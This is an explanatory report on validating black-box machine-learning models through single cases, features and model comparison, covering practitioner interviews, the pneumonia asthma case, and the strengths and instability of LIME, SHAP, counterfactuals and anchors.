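# Validating black-box machine-learning models with single cases, features and model comparison

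## What does it mean to validate a black-box model, and what are the three levels?

Validating a predictive model means finding out whether it is fit for its intended use. A bank does this before using a model to score loan applications, and a hospital does it before using one to help decide whom to admit. Most of these models are supervised machine-learning models. A developer gives a learning algorithm a table of past cases with known outcomes, and the algorithm searches for a rule that predicts the outcome from the other columns, called features. In a loan model, each row is a past borrower, the features are facts such as income, age and existing debt, and the outcome is whether the borrower repaid.

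Training data are the rows that the algorithm learns from. A flexible model can fit them almost perfectly by memorising their chance details, so developers keep other rows out of training and score the model on these held-out data. The simplest score is accuracy, the share of held-out cases that the model gets right. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a guideline for reporting clinical prediction models, recommends that the two sets have no participants in common and that the held-out set represent the people on whom doctors will use the model. It avoids calling the held-out rows "validation data" because some researchers use that term for data that helped to tune the model and others for data that played no part in building it.

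White-box models are simple enough for a person to read. Hong, Hullman and Bertini (2020), in *Human Factors in Model Interpretability*, count decision trees and logistic regression (a weighted sum of the features, turned into a probability) as white boxes, and neural networks and random forests (large collections of decision trees whose predictions are combined) as black boxes. The line is not sharp, since a decision tree with thousands of branches is too large to read in practice. A model can also be a black box because it is secret. For example, a bank that buys a model from a vendor may never receive the code or the training data. In both cases, the person checking the model has to feed it inputs and look at the outputs.

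### Validation and its neighbours

*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, follows an international standard in defining validation as objective evidence that a system meets the requirements of "a specific intended use or application". A model is therefore valid only for a particular use. US bank regulators take a similar view in the Federal Reserve's non-binding *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which replaced guidance from 2011. They describe validation as an evaluation of whether a model performs as expected, including its reliability and limits. Where a model's theoretical construction is hard to assess, they suggest interpretability measures or benchmarking against other models as more practical checks. They also warn that a sound model with accurate outputs still carries high risk if a bank misapplies it.

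The definition of validation is still unsettled. NIST published a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* in August 2026 and asked for comments on how to define validation and related terms. Collins and colleagues write that there is no such thing as a validated prediction model, and they prefer the word "evaluation". Their objection is fair when "validated" is used as a stamp of approval. Here, validation means gathering evidence, beyond a model's average score on held-out data, on whether the model is fit for a stated use. This evidence can be strong or weak, and it can go out of date.

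Model selection is a different task from validation. A developer trains several models and keeps the best one, which may still be unfit for use. Both tasks involve comparing models, but the developer does it to rank them, while the validator studies the cases where another model gives a different answer to learn about the model being validated.

Validation is also different from explaining a decision to the person it affects. The head of AI at one bank told Hong and colleagues that when the bank denies a loan, its representative must be able to justify the decision to the customer. Representatives also look for reasons they can act on to turn a refusal into an approval. Such an explanation only has to be true of that one customer and of some use to her. It may not help a validator judge the model, because a bank can have a presentable reason for every refusal even when the model is refusing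 the wrong people.

### A good score for a bad reason

The best-known case against relying on the average score comes from a healthcare project of the mid-1990s. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the project, which aimed to predict each pneumonia patient's probability of death so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk ones as outpatients. One of its datasets had 46 features for each of 14,199 patients, 10.86% of whom died. Accuracy is a poor measure here because a model that predicts survival for everyone is right 89% of the time. The usual alternative is the AUC, the probability that the model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Neural networks did best, scoring 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression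 on one dataset and leading by about 0.02 on the dataset of 14,199 patients.

The project also tried a method that produces if-then rules. It was less accurate than the networks, but people could read what it had learned. One of its rules was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real, because asthmatics who arrived with pneumonia usually went straight into intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But the model was meant for deciding who needs a hospital bed, and a hospital that followed this rule would send asthmatics home without the treatment that had lowered their risk.

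Testing on held-out data could not expose this, because the test patients came from the same records as the training patients and had received the same kind of care. Learning the asthma pattern would therefore improve a model's score on them.

The researchers decided against using the networks on patients and used logistic regression instead. That model had also learned the asthma pattern, but they could see its weight for asthma and easily change it from negative to positive. They could have repaired the network too, for instance by retraining it without asthmatics, but they had no way of knowing what else needed repair. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also have received aggressive care, and the network might have learned to send them home too.

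Caruana and colleagues infer from the other models trained on the data that the network had learned the asthma pattern; they report no direct test of the network. The inference is safe enough, and their later work gives some support to the wider worry. In 2015 they trained a modern readable model on the 14,199 patients. It adds up a separate curve for each feature and a few terms for pairs of features, and its AUC was 0.857, slightly above the 0.846 of a random forest. The model had learned the asthma pattern. It also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, two patterns that nobody had noticed in the 1990s. The researchers suspected the same cause, earlier and more aggressive care, but had not confirmed it.

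None of these patterns is a mistake in itself. Caruana (2017) points out in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* that an insurer estimating how much money to set aside would predict better with the asthma effect left in. The same model, with the same score, would endanger patients if used to guide their care.

### Instance, feature and model

If the average score is not enough to validate a model, the validator has to look at something else. Hong and colleagues interviewed practitioners and found that they looked at single cases, features and comparisons between models, which are the three levels of validation.

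| Level | What the validator examines | A question about a loan model |
|---|---|---|
| Instance | A single case or a handful of cases | Is it sensible to refuse this applicant? |
| Feature | One feature, or a group of them, across a dataset | Does the predicted risk fall as income rises? |
| Model | Two or more models built for the same task | Which applicants does the new model refuse that the old one would accept? |

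The levels can catch different faults, as the pneumonia problem shows. Suppose a doctor had given the network an asthmatic patient's record, then the same record with asthma removed. If the network had learned the pattern, its predicted risk would have gone up, a result absurd enough to alarm her. But she would have had to think of testing asthma first. Someone testing all 46 features in turn would have reached it without needing to suspect it. Comparing the network's predictions with those of logistic regression might have missed the fault, since two models that share a fault tend to give similar predictions for the cases it affects. People did eventually find the fault through a rival model, but only because they could read its rules.

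Writers on explainable AI usually divide explanations by scope instead, into local explanations of a single prediction and global explanations of the model's general behavior. Instance-level checks use local explanations and feature-level checks mostly use global ones, although a check on one group, such as applicants under 25, falls somewhere in between. Model comparison does not fit this division because both kinds of explanation describe one model at a time. A validator can compare two models through their local or global explanations, or without explanations, by listing the cases on which the models disagree.

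Many authors use "model-level" for a global account of one model. Caruana and colleagues, for example, contrast understanding "at the per-patient level" with understanding at the "macro-model level", meaning their single model as a whole. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (Paterakis, Castellani and colleagues, 2025) cites an influential survey that lists "model explanation" and "outcome explanation" as separate problems, where "model" again refers to one model. In this report, the model level always means a comparison of two or more models for the same task. A global account of one model's features belongs to the feature level.

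### What an explanation can be evidence of

Checks on cases and features often rely on post-hoc explanations, which a separate method computes after the model is trained. A typical explanation lists attributions, which are numbers for how much each feature contributed to a prediction. The value of these explanations for validation is disputed. The position paper *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (2026) lists among its open questions whether explanation methods help validate models for deployment, and whether validation needs them at all.

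*Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) separates two properties that are easy to confuse. A model is reliable if its predictions match what happens in the world, and an explanation is faithful if it correctly reports what the model does. Even a perfectly reliable model with a perfectly faithful explanation can reach its answers by a process that has nothing to do with how the world works, because neither property involves comparing the model's process with the real one.

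Their main example is a study by DeGrave and colleagues, who trained networks to detect a viral infection from chest X-rays. The networks did well on held-out images. Heat maps of the regions that drove the predictions highlighted the lungs, but also the image edges and the markers that radiographers place to show left and right. The positive and negative images had come from different sources, and the markers revealed the source. At new hospitals the networks lost about half their performance. The heat maps accurately showed what the networks used, but they displayed the markers in the same way as the lungs. A person had to know where the images came from and what radiologists look for to recognize that the markers, unlike the lungs, were a misleading shortcut.

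Testing a model at new hospitals will not always reveal that it relies on a misleading feature. Oh and Jin consider a feature that accompanies the disease in every population anyone can test, which may be true of how patients are positioned for the X-ray. A model that uses the positioning and a model that uses signs of the disease would then make identical predictions on all the available data, so no score could separate them. An X-ray of a sick patient positioned like a healthy one would distinguish the two models, but somebody has to create or seek out that case deliberately, and needs to know enough about X-rays to think of it.

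Oh and Jin are writing about scientists who hope to learn about a disease from a model, whereas a validator only needs to learn about the model itself. A faithful explanation is evidence that a network relies on the markers, which is worth knowing whatever the biology turns out to be. People who know the field then have to judge whether this reliance is a fault, as doctors did in the asthma case. Validators also need to check that the explanation is faithful. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* reports a survey in which 11.6% of respondents had not evaluated whether their explanations were correct, and believed them because they fitted expectations. This is a poor habit for a validator, who is looking for behaviour that nobody expected.

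Even a perfectly faithful explanation of one prediction may support no conclusion about the next. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) proves a result of this kind for tabular data. It considers all the models in some class that agree with the real one on a given case. An explanation of that case is informative if keeping only the models with the same explanation narrows down the possible predictions on other cases. For classes of unlimited complexity, such as decision trees of any depth, several popular kinds of explanation narrow down nothing. For example, telling a refused applicant that the model would have approved her with 3,000 more in income does not rule out a refusal at 3,100 more. Explaining more cases does not help, as long as their number is finite. The same explanations do become informative if the validator knows that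 the model is simple, for example that the tree is shallow.

The theorem concerns what a person can rule out with certainty. Models trained on real data may well be better behaved than the model class allows, and Günther and colleagues leave open what one could conclude with high probability. They accept that explanations are a useful heuristic for debugging, where an odd attribution is a reason to run a test and an occasional false lead does little harm. DeGrave and colleagues followed up their heat maps with such a test. They swapped the markers between positive and negative images, and the networks' output changed far more than when they swapped random patches of the same size.

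## How do practitioners say they validate their models?

The three levels of validation come from Hong and colleagues' interviews with 22 practitioners about their own work. The researchers started with acquaintances in industry who built or used advanced machine-learning models, and asked them to suggest people at other companies. They invited people who had run into interpretability problems or had to communicate their models' results. The 22 worked at 20 companies, in fields such as banking, healthcare, social media, transport and manufacturing. Seventeen were data scientists or machine-learning engineers. The rest were two software engineers who built interpretability tools, two product managers and a user-experience researcher. These interviews can show that a practice exists, but not how common it is, because people who care about interpretability tend to recommend others who do.

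The interviews lasted 52 minutes on average. The researchers asked about each person's projects, when and why interpretability had mattered in them, who else took part, and what had been difficult. Hong and Bertini each labelled passages in some of the transcripts, compared their labels and agreed on a common structure, which they then refined using the remaining interviews. Hullman went through the material separately. The three levels, which the researchers call "interpretability lenses", came out of this analysis. The fact that the interviewees weren't choosing from a list supports them, though another team might have divided the same answers differently.

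### What people did with cases, features and models

The three lenses apply once builders have prototypes to examine. Hong and colleagues report that experts typically combined all three, but do not say how many people used each.

To validate models with single cases, builders commonly put together sets of test cases for which somebody knew how the model should behave. They usually chose these with domain experts, who knew more about the field and the needs of the business. For a loan model, an experienced analyst might supply a few applications that any sensible lender would refuse. Builders also searched for edge cases, on which a model is very uncertain or may behave unexpectedly. A doctor who worked on a model that predicts deaths said his team wanted to achieve high accuracy and also to prevent "catastrophic misclassification", such as a failure to treat a critical patient in intensive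 care.

When a model got a test case wrong, builders wanted to know why. Many had tried LIME and SHAP, two methods that estimate how much each feature contributed to a single prediction. They were generally uneasy about both, and one builder complained that LIME gave very different results from run to run.

Builders ranked features by importance and asked whether the ones driving most decisions were plausible. The CEO of a consulting firm also read further down the list. He found that the top features were usually "rather banal things", while the fifth or sixth might be new to the client. He was looking for something the business could influence, not for faults, but reading further down is also useful for validation, because a feature that matters a great deal to a few cases, as a history of asthma might, can rank low when importance is averaged over everyone.

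The head of machine learning at an internet company turned people's expectations about features into constraints on the model. Her users might expect that better grades or a better law-school admission test score should never count against an applicant. Her team could build a model that obeys this rule and guarantee to users that it does. The constraint can also serve as a check. If imposing it greatly reduces accuracy, either the expectation is wrong or something in the data needs explaining. She said that she lacked good debugging tools for finding out why.

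Comparing models was one of the most frequent tasks that practitioners described. They compared models with different training settings, features, datasets or learning algorithms, and compared new models with the ones already in use. The head of data science at a healthcare company said his team generally kept the dataset the same when comparing models. Yet Hong and colleagues found "no established methodology or common set of tools" for comparison. The one notable exception they knew of among interpretability tools was a system called Manifold.

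Much of this comparing sounds like model selection, since people described building, comparing and refining a growing set of models. The researchers say the purpose was to investigate the strengths and weaknesses of different models, which is closer to validation. But they give no example of anyone using a disagreement between two models to find a fault in one.

Some of the faults people described lay outside the model. One lead data scientist had asked a colleague to look over a model's parameters before it went into a larger system, and was told to reuse the ones from last time. When something then went wrong, it was hard to tell whether the model or the data engineering around it had caused the problem. Checking cases may reveal that something is wrong, but none of the three lenses is designed to find a fault in the surrounding software.

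### Builders, breakers and consumers

Hong and colleagues sort the people involved into three roles, and one person can hold several. Model builders design, train and test the model and connect it to the organisation's data. Model breakers, who may know little about machine learning, check that the model does what it should. They include domain experts such as doctors and business analysts, product managers who represent the product's needs, and auditors who check that the model meets legal requirements. Model consumers, such as a bank representative handling a loan request, use the predictions in their work.

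Builders and breakers need each other because a builder can run any test but may not recognise an absurd answer, while a doctor would recognise it but may be unable to query the model or read its output. So much of the validation took place in meetings. The doctor with the mortality model met its builders about every three weeks to give feedback, "over, and over, and over again". A data scientist at another healthcare company said that talking to people in other roles sometimes revealed a feature that was improperly coded or was biasing the model overwhelmingly. These meetings were hard to run well, partly because builders often could not tell what the others did not know.

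Validation was a negotiation because the experts could be wrong too. The consulting CEO used "superstition" to mean a client's false belief about what drives an outcome. He tried to find out what his clients expected, and he thought most of their expectations would prove true. When a model contradicts an expert, someone has to decide which one to correct. In the interviews, this was often the model's builder, who relied on her own sense of the right answer. This weakens the process because a builder has reasons to side with her model.

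Trust between colleagues also affected how closely people checked models. A data scientist in banking had spent years winning over the internal audit, legal and compliance teams. In return, his team was freer to choose which types of model to use and faced less demanding monitoring. This may be reasonable if he earned the trust with good evidence, but a good record on earlier models is not evidence about the next one. The user-experience researcher said that when enough colleagues call an AI system reliable, others build on it without checking, until there are "layered assumptions on top of assumptions".

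None of the 22 interviewees had the job title of auditor, so the evidence about auditors comes mostly from builders. An auditor might describe the same meetings quite differently. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that they did not hear directly from every role and that their account reflects the views of people with a technical background.

### Later interviews

*From Discovery to Adoption* (Ashtari, Mullins and colleagues, 2023) found the same social difficulties in interviews with 18 practitioners who worked with text at one large technology company. Their tasks varied, but they had nearly identical problems with interpretability methods. These came from how people formulated the problem, the social nature of the investigations and the lack of standard practices across teams. The researchers then showed early design ideas to seven practitioners, and concluded that even self-described experts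 are "perpetual intermediates" who would benefit from regular training.

Two of these problems stand out in *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?* (Habiba, Habib and colleagues, 2024), which reports interviews with 14 practitioners at 11 companies, nine of them German. Ten of the 14 had trouble communicating with non-technical people, and seven said they had to decide case by case how to explain a model because there were no standardised approaches.

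*Trade-offs in Financial AI* (Evite, Svetlova and Bucur, 2025) gives an example of the communication problem in finance. It reports 20 interviews held between April and November 2025 with people at banks, AI vendors and consultancies, mostly in Europe. One interviewee had built a credit model that used unusual features, such as how often a customer logged into the bank's app. He showed SHAP plots to the business team, who could not understand them because they "were so used to the regression coefficients". The team could judge the model only after he had sorted the features by hand into those with a linear, an inverse or a complex effect.

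The later studies differ from the 2020 account on how widely people use such methods. Hong's interviewees had been experimenting with LIME and SHAP. Habiba and colleagues say that practitioners use both frequently, although they identify only about five of their 14 interviewees as users. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) gives better numbers, from a survey of 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had used an explanation method. Of these, 70.6% had used feature attribution, across 16 techniques. When choosing a method, 52.9% had gone by ease of implementation or good documentation, and only 29.4% by rigorous research backing.

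Practitioners remain uneasy about explanation methods despite their wider use. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed ten people in industry and five at universities about explaining models that process text. Of the 15, 73% were not very satisfied with the methods they used, and one of the practitioners' main challenges was judging the quality of explanations.

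Regulation is also more prominent in the 2025 finance interviews. Many participants in the 2020 study gave compliance as a reason for wanting interpretability. Those whom Evite and colleagues interviewed mostly treated compliance and accuracy as conditions that a system must meet before anyone considers its other merits. A consultant who certifies AI systems said that a system without explainability would not get approval. Two project managers at one bank said that European regulators do not allow black-box models in decision-making at all. By contrast, an executive at an AI vendor in a less regulated market said that he does not really get questions about how a model works. If these accounts are typical, how thoroughly a model is checked depends partly on whether a regulator will ask about it.

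The later studies cover the three lenses much less because they were mainly about explanation. Habiba and colleagues asked how people define explainability, what they do to provide it, what gets in the way and what they trade off against it. The interview guide of Dhaini and colleagues covers motives, methods, satisfaction and challenges. Evite and colleagues asked what explanations people had and when these mattered, then had them rank accuracy, ease of understanding, compliance, cost and speed. Cases and features come up in the answers because attribution methods deal with them. None of the three teams set out to ask how people compare models, and comparison comes up mostly as a general trade-off. For example, seven of Habiba's 14 interviewees said that making a model more explainable tends to reduce its accuracy. It is therefore unclear from these interviews whether practitioners have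 found a method for comparing models since 2020.

### What the interviews leave out

All of this evidence comes from practitioners' own accounts of their work. Evite and colleagues note that they could not verify these accounts and that silent failures, such as abandoned projects, may be missing from them. The interviewers may also have influenced the answers. One finance interviewee suggested that a criterion might rank last only because of how the interviewers had presented the options. Habiba and colleagues showed people slides about explainable AI and requirements engineering (working out what a system must do) immediately before interviewing them.

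The samples also share a bias. Most of these teams recruited through their own contacts and referrals. Dhaini and colleagues also approached strangers, but only 14 of the 94 experts they contacted showed interest in an interview. People who never look at an explanation, or who validate a model by its average score alone, had little reason to take part. The later studies also included few people whose main job is checking other people's models. Dhaini's 15 interviewees included one "model steward" at a financial company, and Evite's 20 included two who worked partly as internal regulators.

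The most serious gap for a validator is that nobody measured whether any of these practices catches faults. Interviewees could describe badly coded features that came to light in conversation, but they could not report faults that everybody missed. Practitioners may also be less careful than they say, since Hong and colleagues cite research in which data scientists often misused interpretability tools and trusted the results too much.

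People's sense that a method helped them is a poor substitute for such a measurement. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 76.5% of the 34 respondents said explanation methods had helped them moderately or significantly, but 44.1% said they had not known how to check the quality of an explanation. At least seven respondents must therefore have given both answers.

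## What can single cases show about a model?

Some checks on single cases need no explanation method, such as the test cases and edge cases that Hong's interviewees described. A test case has an expected answer to compare with the model's prediction.

Edge cases include an applicant just below the cut-off, the oldest customer in the data and a form with half its fields blank. A validator can often recognise a wrong answer for such a case even if nobody knows the right one, for example when the model confidently approves a nearly blank form.

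A validator can also change an input slightly and run the model again. Some changes should make no difference. If a loan model gives a different answer when only the application's reference number changes, the model has a fault, whichever answer was right. Other changes should move the output in a known direction. For example, extra debt should not make the model rate an otherwise identical applicant as safer.

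Ribeiro (2018), in *Model-Agnostic Explanations and Evaluation of Machine Learning*, built two checks of this kind, mainly for models that answer questions. The first searches for rewordings that keep a question's meaning but change the model's answer. A person then reviews the rewording rules, since some of them do alter the meaning. The second compares the answers to related questions. For example, a model that counts two dogs in a photograph should answer yes when asked whether there are any dogs. For both checks, the validator only needs to know how two answers should be related, which is often easier than knowing the right answer to either.

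All of these checks depend on somebody thinking of the right case or change, as with asthma in the pneumonia project. Explanation methods can help by suggesting which features to test.

### Attributions from LIME and SHAP

LIME assumes that a complicated model may behave simply near any one case. As Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin describe in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the method first makes thousands of altered copies of the case, for example by deleting random words from a text or changing the values in a row of a table. It runs the model on every copy and weights each copy by $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where $D$ is the copy's distance from the original and $\sigma$, the kernel width, sets how slowly the weight falls with distance. Finally, it fits a linear model, usually with only a few features, to the weighted predictions. The coefficients of this linear model are the attributions.

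The best example in "'Why Should I Trust You?': Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier" is a classifier that sorts newsgroup messages into Christianity and atheism. It got 94% of held-out messages right. But when LIME explained one prediction, the influential words included "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. On web pages about the same two subjects, the classifier was right 57.3% of the time, not much better than guessing.

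Ribeiro and colleagues also trained a model to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, to see whether people would notice. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students, 10 of whom said they trusted the model. After the students saw LIME's explanations, only 3 still did, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible clue rose from 12 to 25. No comparison group looked at the same pictures twice without explanations, so some of this improvement may have come from the second look.

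SHAP estimates Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Here the "winnings" are the gap between the model's average prediction and its prediction for the case. Suppose a model's predicted risk of default is 0.20 when neither of two features is known, 0.30 when only *a* is known, 0.25 when only *b* is known and 0.50 when both are. The gap to divide is 0.30. How much each feature adds depends on which comes first, so the method averages over both orders:

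| Order | Added by *a* | Added by *b* |
|---|---|---|
| *a*, then *b* | 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10 | 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 |
| *b*, then *a* | 0.50 − 0.25 = 0.25 | 0.25 − 0.20 = 0.05 |
| Average | 0.175 | 0.125 |

The two averages are the Shapley values, and they add up to 0.30. For a set $F$ of any number of features, the value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

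where $v(S)$ is the model's average output when only the features in $S$ are known. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. With two features, it is always one half.

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP and showed that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties: they add up to the gap, they give nothing to a missing feature, and a change to the model can lower a feature's value only if it lowers that feature's contribution in at least one combination. Shapley values can still be hard to interpret. In the example, *a* raises the risk by 0.10 or 0.25 depending on whether *b* is known, but its Shapley value of 0.175 doesn't show this.

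Exact values also require a lot of computation. With 20 features, the formula uses more than 500,000 combinations for each feature. KernelSHAP, the version for black-box models, therefore samples combinations and estimates the values with a weighted linear regression, much as LIME does but with different weights.

### Profiles, counterfactuals and anchors

A ceteris paribus profile shows how the prediction for one case changes as one feature varies and all the others stay fixed. For a case $x$ and a model $f$, the profile for feature $j$ is the curve $h(z) = f(x \text{ with feature } j \text{ set to } z)$. Goldstein and colleagues drew such curves for many cases at once in *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2013). *DALEX* (2018), which describes a software package for explaining models, suggests using profiles to check constraints, such as a rule that predicted risk must never fall as debt rises.

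The textbook chapter *Ceteris-paribus Profiles* gives an example from a random forest that predicts who survived the sinking of the Titanic. For a 47-year-old man in first class, the predicted probability of survival is 0.246. Changing his class to second lowers it to 0.054, and changing it to deck crew raises it to 0.454. But his other features stay the same, so the last case describes a crew member who paid a fare of 25. According to the chapter, varying one feature alone can create unrealistic cases when features are correlated, such as a very small apartment with many rooms.

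A counterfactual explanation identifies a small change to a case that would produce a wanted prediction. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter and colleagues, 2017) describes the ideal one as changing the values as little as possible. A computer can search for the changed case $x'$ by minimising $\lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$. The first term measures how far the prediction $f(x')$ is from the wanted output $y'$, the second measures how far $x'$ is from the original case $x$, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018) gives the example of a model that refuses a loan to an unemployed applicant aged 25 or under but would grant it if she were over 25. A validator would want to know why age has this effect.

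What a counterfactual shows depends on how one measures distance. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) points out that features rarely share a meaningful scale, so it is unclear whether 3,000 more in income is a smaller change than two more years in a job. One case can have many counterfactuals, and there is little agreement on which are best. *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 14 methods and 18 datasets that scores whether the prediction changes, how far the case moves, how many features change and how realistic the result is. Most of the methods for single cases reliably changed the prediction. According to *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026), there are no clear guidelines for evaluating counterfactuals beyond checking that the prediction changes.

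This matters more to an applicant who wants advice than to a validator. Any realistic counterfactual is a fact about the model that anyone can confirm by running the model on the changed case. Realism is important because the same kind of search can produce an image that looks unchanged to a person but gets a completely different label. Wachter and colleagues suggest this happens because the altered image lies slightly outside the space of real images.

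An anchor is an if-then rule for which cases that satisfy it nearly always get the same prediction. Ribeiro's method builds anchors by adding conditions from the case being explained, one at a time. For each candidate rule, it samples other cases that satisfy the rule, runs the model on them and estimates the rule's precision, which is the share that get the same prediction as the original case. Among the rules that reach the required precision, usually 95%, it picks the one with the highest coverage, which is the share of all cases the rule applies to. For a model of loans on a lending website, one anchor was that if the credit score is 649 or less, the model predicts a bad loan.

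Another model predicted whether released prisoners would be arrested again, and one of its anchors included being male and black. Ribeiro concluded that the model would be unfair if used for bail decisions. The anchor alone does not prove that race changed the prediction, because an anchor's conditions are sufficient for a prediction but may not be necessary. A validator could check by changing the recorded race and running the model again.

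Anchors are useful because it is clear which cases they apply to. Ribeiro asked 26 students to predict what models would do on new cases, and to answer only when very confident. For a model that predicts income, students who had seen one anchor answered 43% of the time and were always right. Those who had seen one LIME explanation answered 89% of the time, and 68% of their answers were right. Near a decision boundary, however, an anchor can become so specific that it is almost useless. For example, the anchor for one prediction with a probability of 0.57 needed nine conditions.

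In a related method, described in *What made you do this?* (2019), Carter, Mueller and colleagues look for a smallest set of feature values that keeps the decision the same when average values replace all the others.

### Why explanations of the same case differ

Profiles and counterfactuals report what the model outputs for particular inputs. LIME and KernelSHAP produce estimates from random samples, so two runs on the same case can give different attributions. Ribeiro and colleagues thought that LIME was fairly robust to this because copies far from the original case get little weight. However, that weight depends on the kernel width, which *Regional Explanations* (2026) describes as hard to choose when there are many features. As *Green LIME* (2025) notes, fixing the random seed makes LIME repeatable. This only hides the variation, because another seed would still give a different answer.

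SHAP also depends on background data. Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so KernelSHAP fills in absent features with values from a set of other rows called the background. A refused applicant may get one explanation when the background is all applicants and another when it is only approved ones. Both can be correct, because each compares the model's output for the applicant with its average output for a different group.

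Filling in features can also create impossible cases. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP values using the values that absent features are likely to take given the known ones, but KernelSHAP simplifies this by treating the features as independent. It may therefore combine an applicant's age of 22 with another person's 30 years of employment. The model's training data contained nobody like this, so its output could be almost anything, but that output still counts towards the attribution. Respecting the correlations avoids this problem, but a feature that the model doesn't use can then receive attribution because it is correlated with one that the model does use.

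Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, notes that LIME and SHAP both run models on unrealistic inputs, and cites research in which this let a developer hide a biased model behind harmless-looking explanations. A bank that checks a vendor's model with these methods could therefore miss bias that the vendor has hidden.

### How much they vary

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, ran SHAP five times on each case, keeping the model unchanged and using 100 new background rows each time. In one example, a neural network refused a loan with high confidence. The first run gave loan amount, existing credit lines and loan duration as the main reasons, and another gave savings, checking account and credit history.

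How often this happens depends on the data. For the same type of network on a dataset of 45,000 borrowers, two runs disagreed about the most important feature 42.9% of the time. On two smaller datasets, the feature that was most important on average came first in about 96–97% of runs. Confident predictions did not always have stable explanations. Much of the instability seems to come from features with nearly equal attributions swapping places, which is harmless if one looks at the attribution values but matters when a bank reports only the top reasons for a refusal.

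Patel compared both methods on 120 people from a census dataset, using a random forest that predicts income. Reruns hardly changed the order of the features. The median correlation between the rankings from two runs was 0.997 for KernelSHAP and 0.944 for LIME. However, LIME's linear models fit poorly, with a median R² of 0.545, so they typically failed to explain almost half of the variation in the forest's output near the case.

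Patel then replaced each person's exact age with the midpoint of an age band, without changing the forest. Depending on the bands, the predicted class changed for only 0.8–5.8% of people. For another 45–94%, the class stayed the same but SHAP's attribution for age changed by more than it normally does between runs. The top three features usually stayed the same, so a validator who wants a short list of features to test would hardly notice the difference, but one who relies on the size of an attribution could be misled.

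Different explanation methods often disagree about which features matter most. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a study by Krishna and colleagues in which the median correlation between the rankings from popular methods was below 0.5. *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) reports that 84% of practitioners in the same study said they had come across conflicting explanations. The problem persists when researchers average attributions over many cases. For a credit-risk model in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026), SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features, but the feature LIME ranked first was only eleventh in SHAP's ranking.

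### What to do about it

There are many proposals for making LIME more stable. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of LIME variants, describes methods that sample near the decision boundary and others that use Bayesian regression, and *Green LIME* replaces random samples with designed ones. For SHAP, Hwang and colleagues found that better sampling of the background reduced disagreement about the leading feature only from 42.9% to 32.0% on the borrower data. Replacing the background with a few cluster averages made reruns much more consistent, but the results often differed from those using the full training data, so an explanation can be stable because the method consistently computes something slightly different.

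Hwang and colleagues recommend running SHAP several times and reporting the spread. This can be slow, since a single run over 9,000 cases took them about 24 hours on one graphics processor. Patel suggests measuring how much an explanation changes on a rerun and ignoring any difference smaller than that. A validator who checks only a few cases can easily do both.

When two explanation methods disagree, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends first checking that they explain the same output and treat absent features in the same way. If they don't, they compute different quantities and need not agree. *XALIGN* (2026), which describes a tool for comparing explanations, treats agreement between methods as a practical sign of robustness. This is reasonable, but KernelSHAP and LIME could also agree because unrealistic inputs mislead both. A safer check is to change a feature to another realistic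 value and rerun the model.

### A fraud team at an insurer

In *Instance-Level Explanations for Fraud Detection*, Collaris, Vink and van Wijk (2018) tried several kinds of explanation at Achmea, a large Dutch insurer. The company had trained a model to detect fraud in sick-leave insurance, using about 40,000 policies with 49 features each. Only 129 of the policies were labelled fraudulent. The model combined 100 random forests of 500 trees each and had an estimated error rate of 27.7%. Fraud experts received only a score for each policy and had to investigate the suspicious ones by hand.

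The researchers built two dashboards. One listed each feature's contribution to the score, together with its profile for that policy. The other showed a few if-then rules that approximated the model near the case. Five fraud experts were very positive about the dashboards and preferred the rules.

But the three techniques gave different results. The features with the largest contributions differed from those whose profiles varied most, and the rules used a third set. Most of the profiles were almost flat because the model relied on combinations of features, so changing one at a time had little effect. A validator who saw only the profiles might have concluded that none of these features mattered.

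The disagreement did not trouble the experts. They and the company's data science teams trusted the explanations even when the researchers prompted them to be critical. The experts also took the explanations as evidence of what causes fraud. Collaris and colleagues report that people liked the dashboards, but not whether anyone detected more fraud or noticed more of the model's mistakes.

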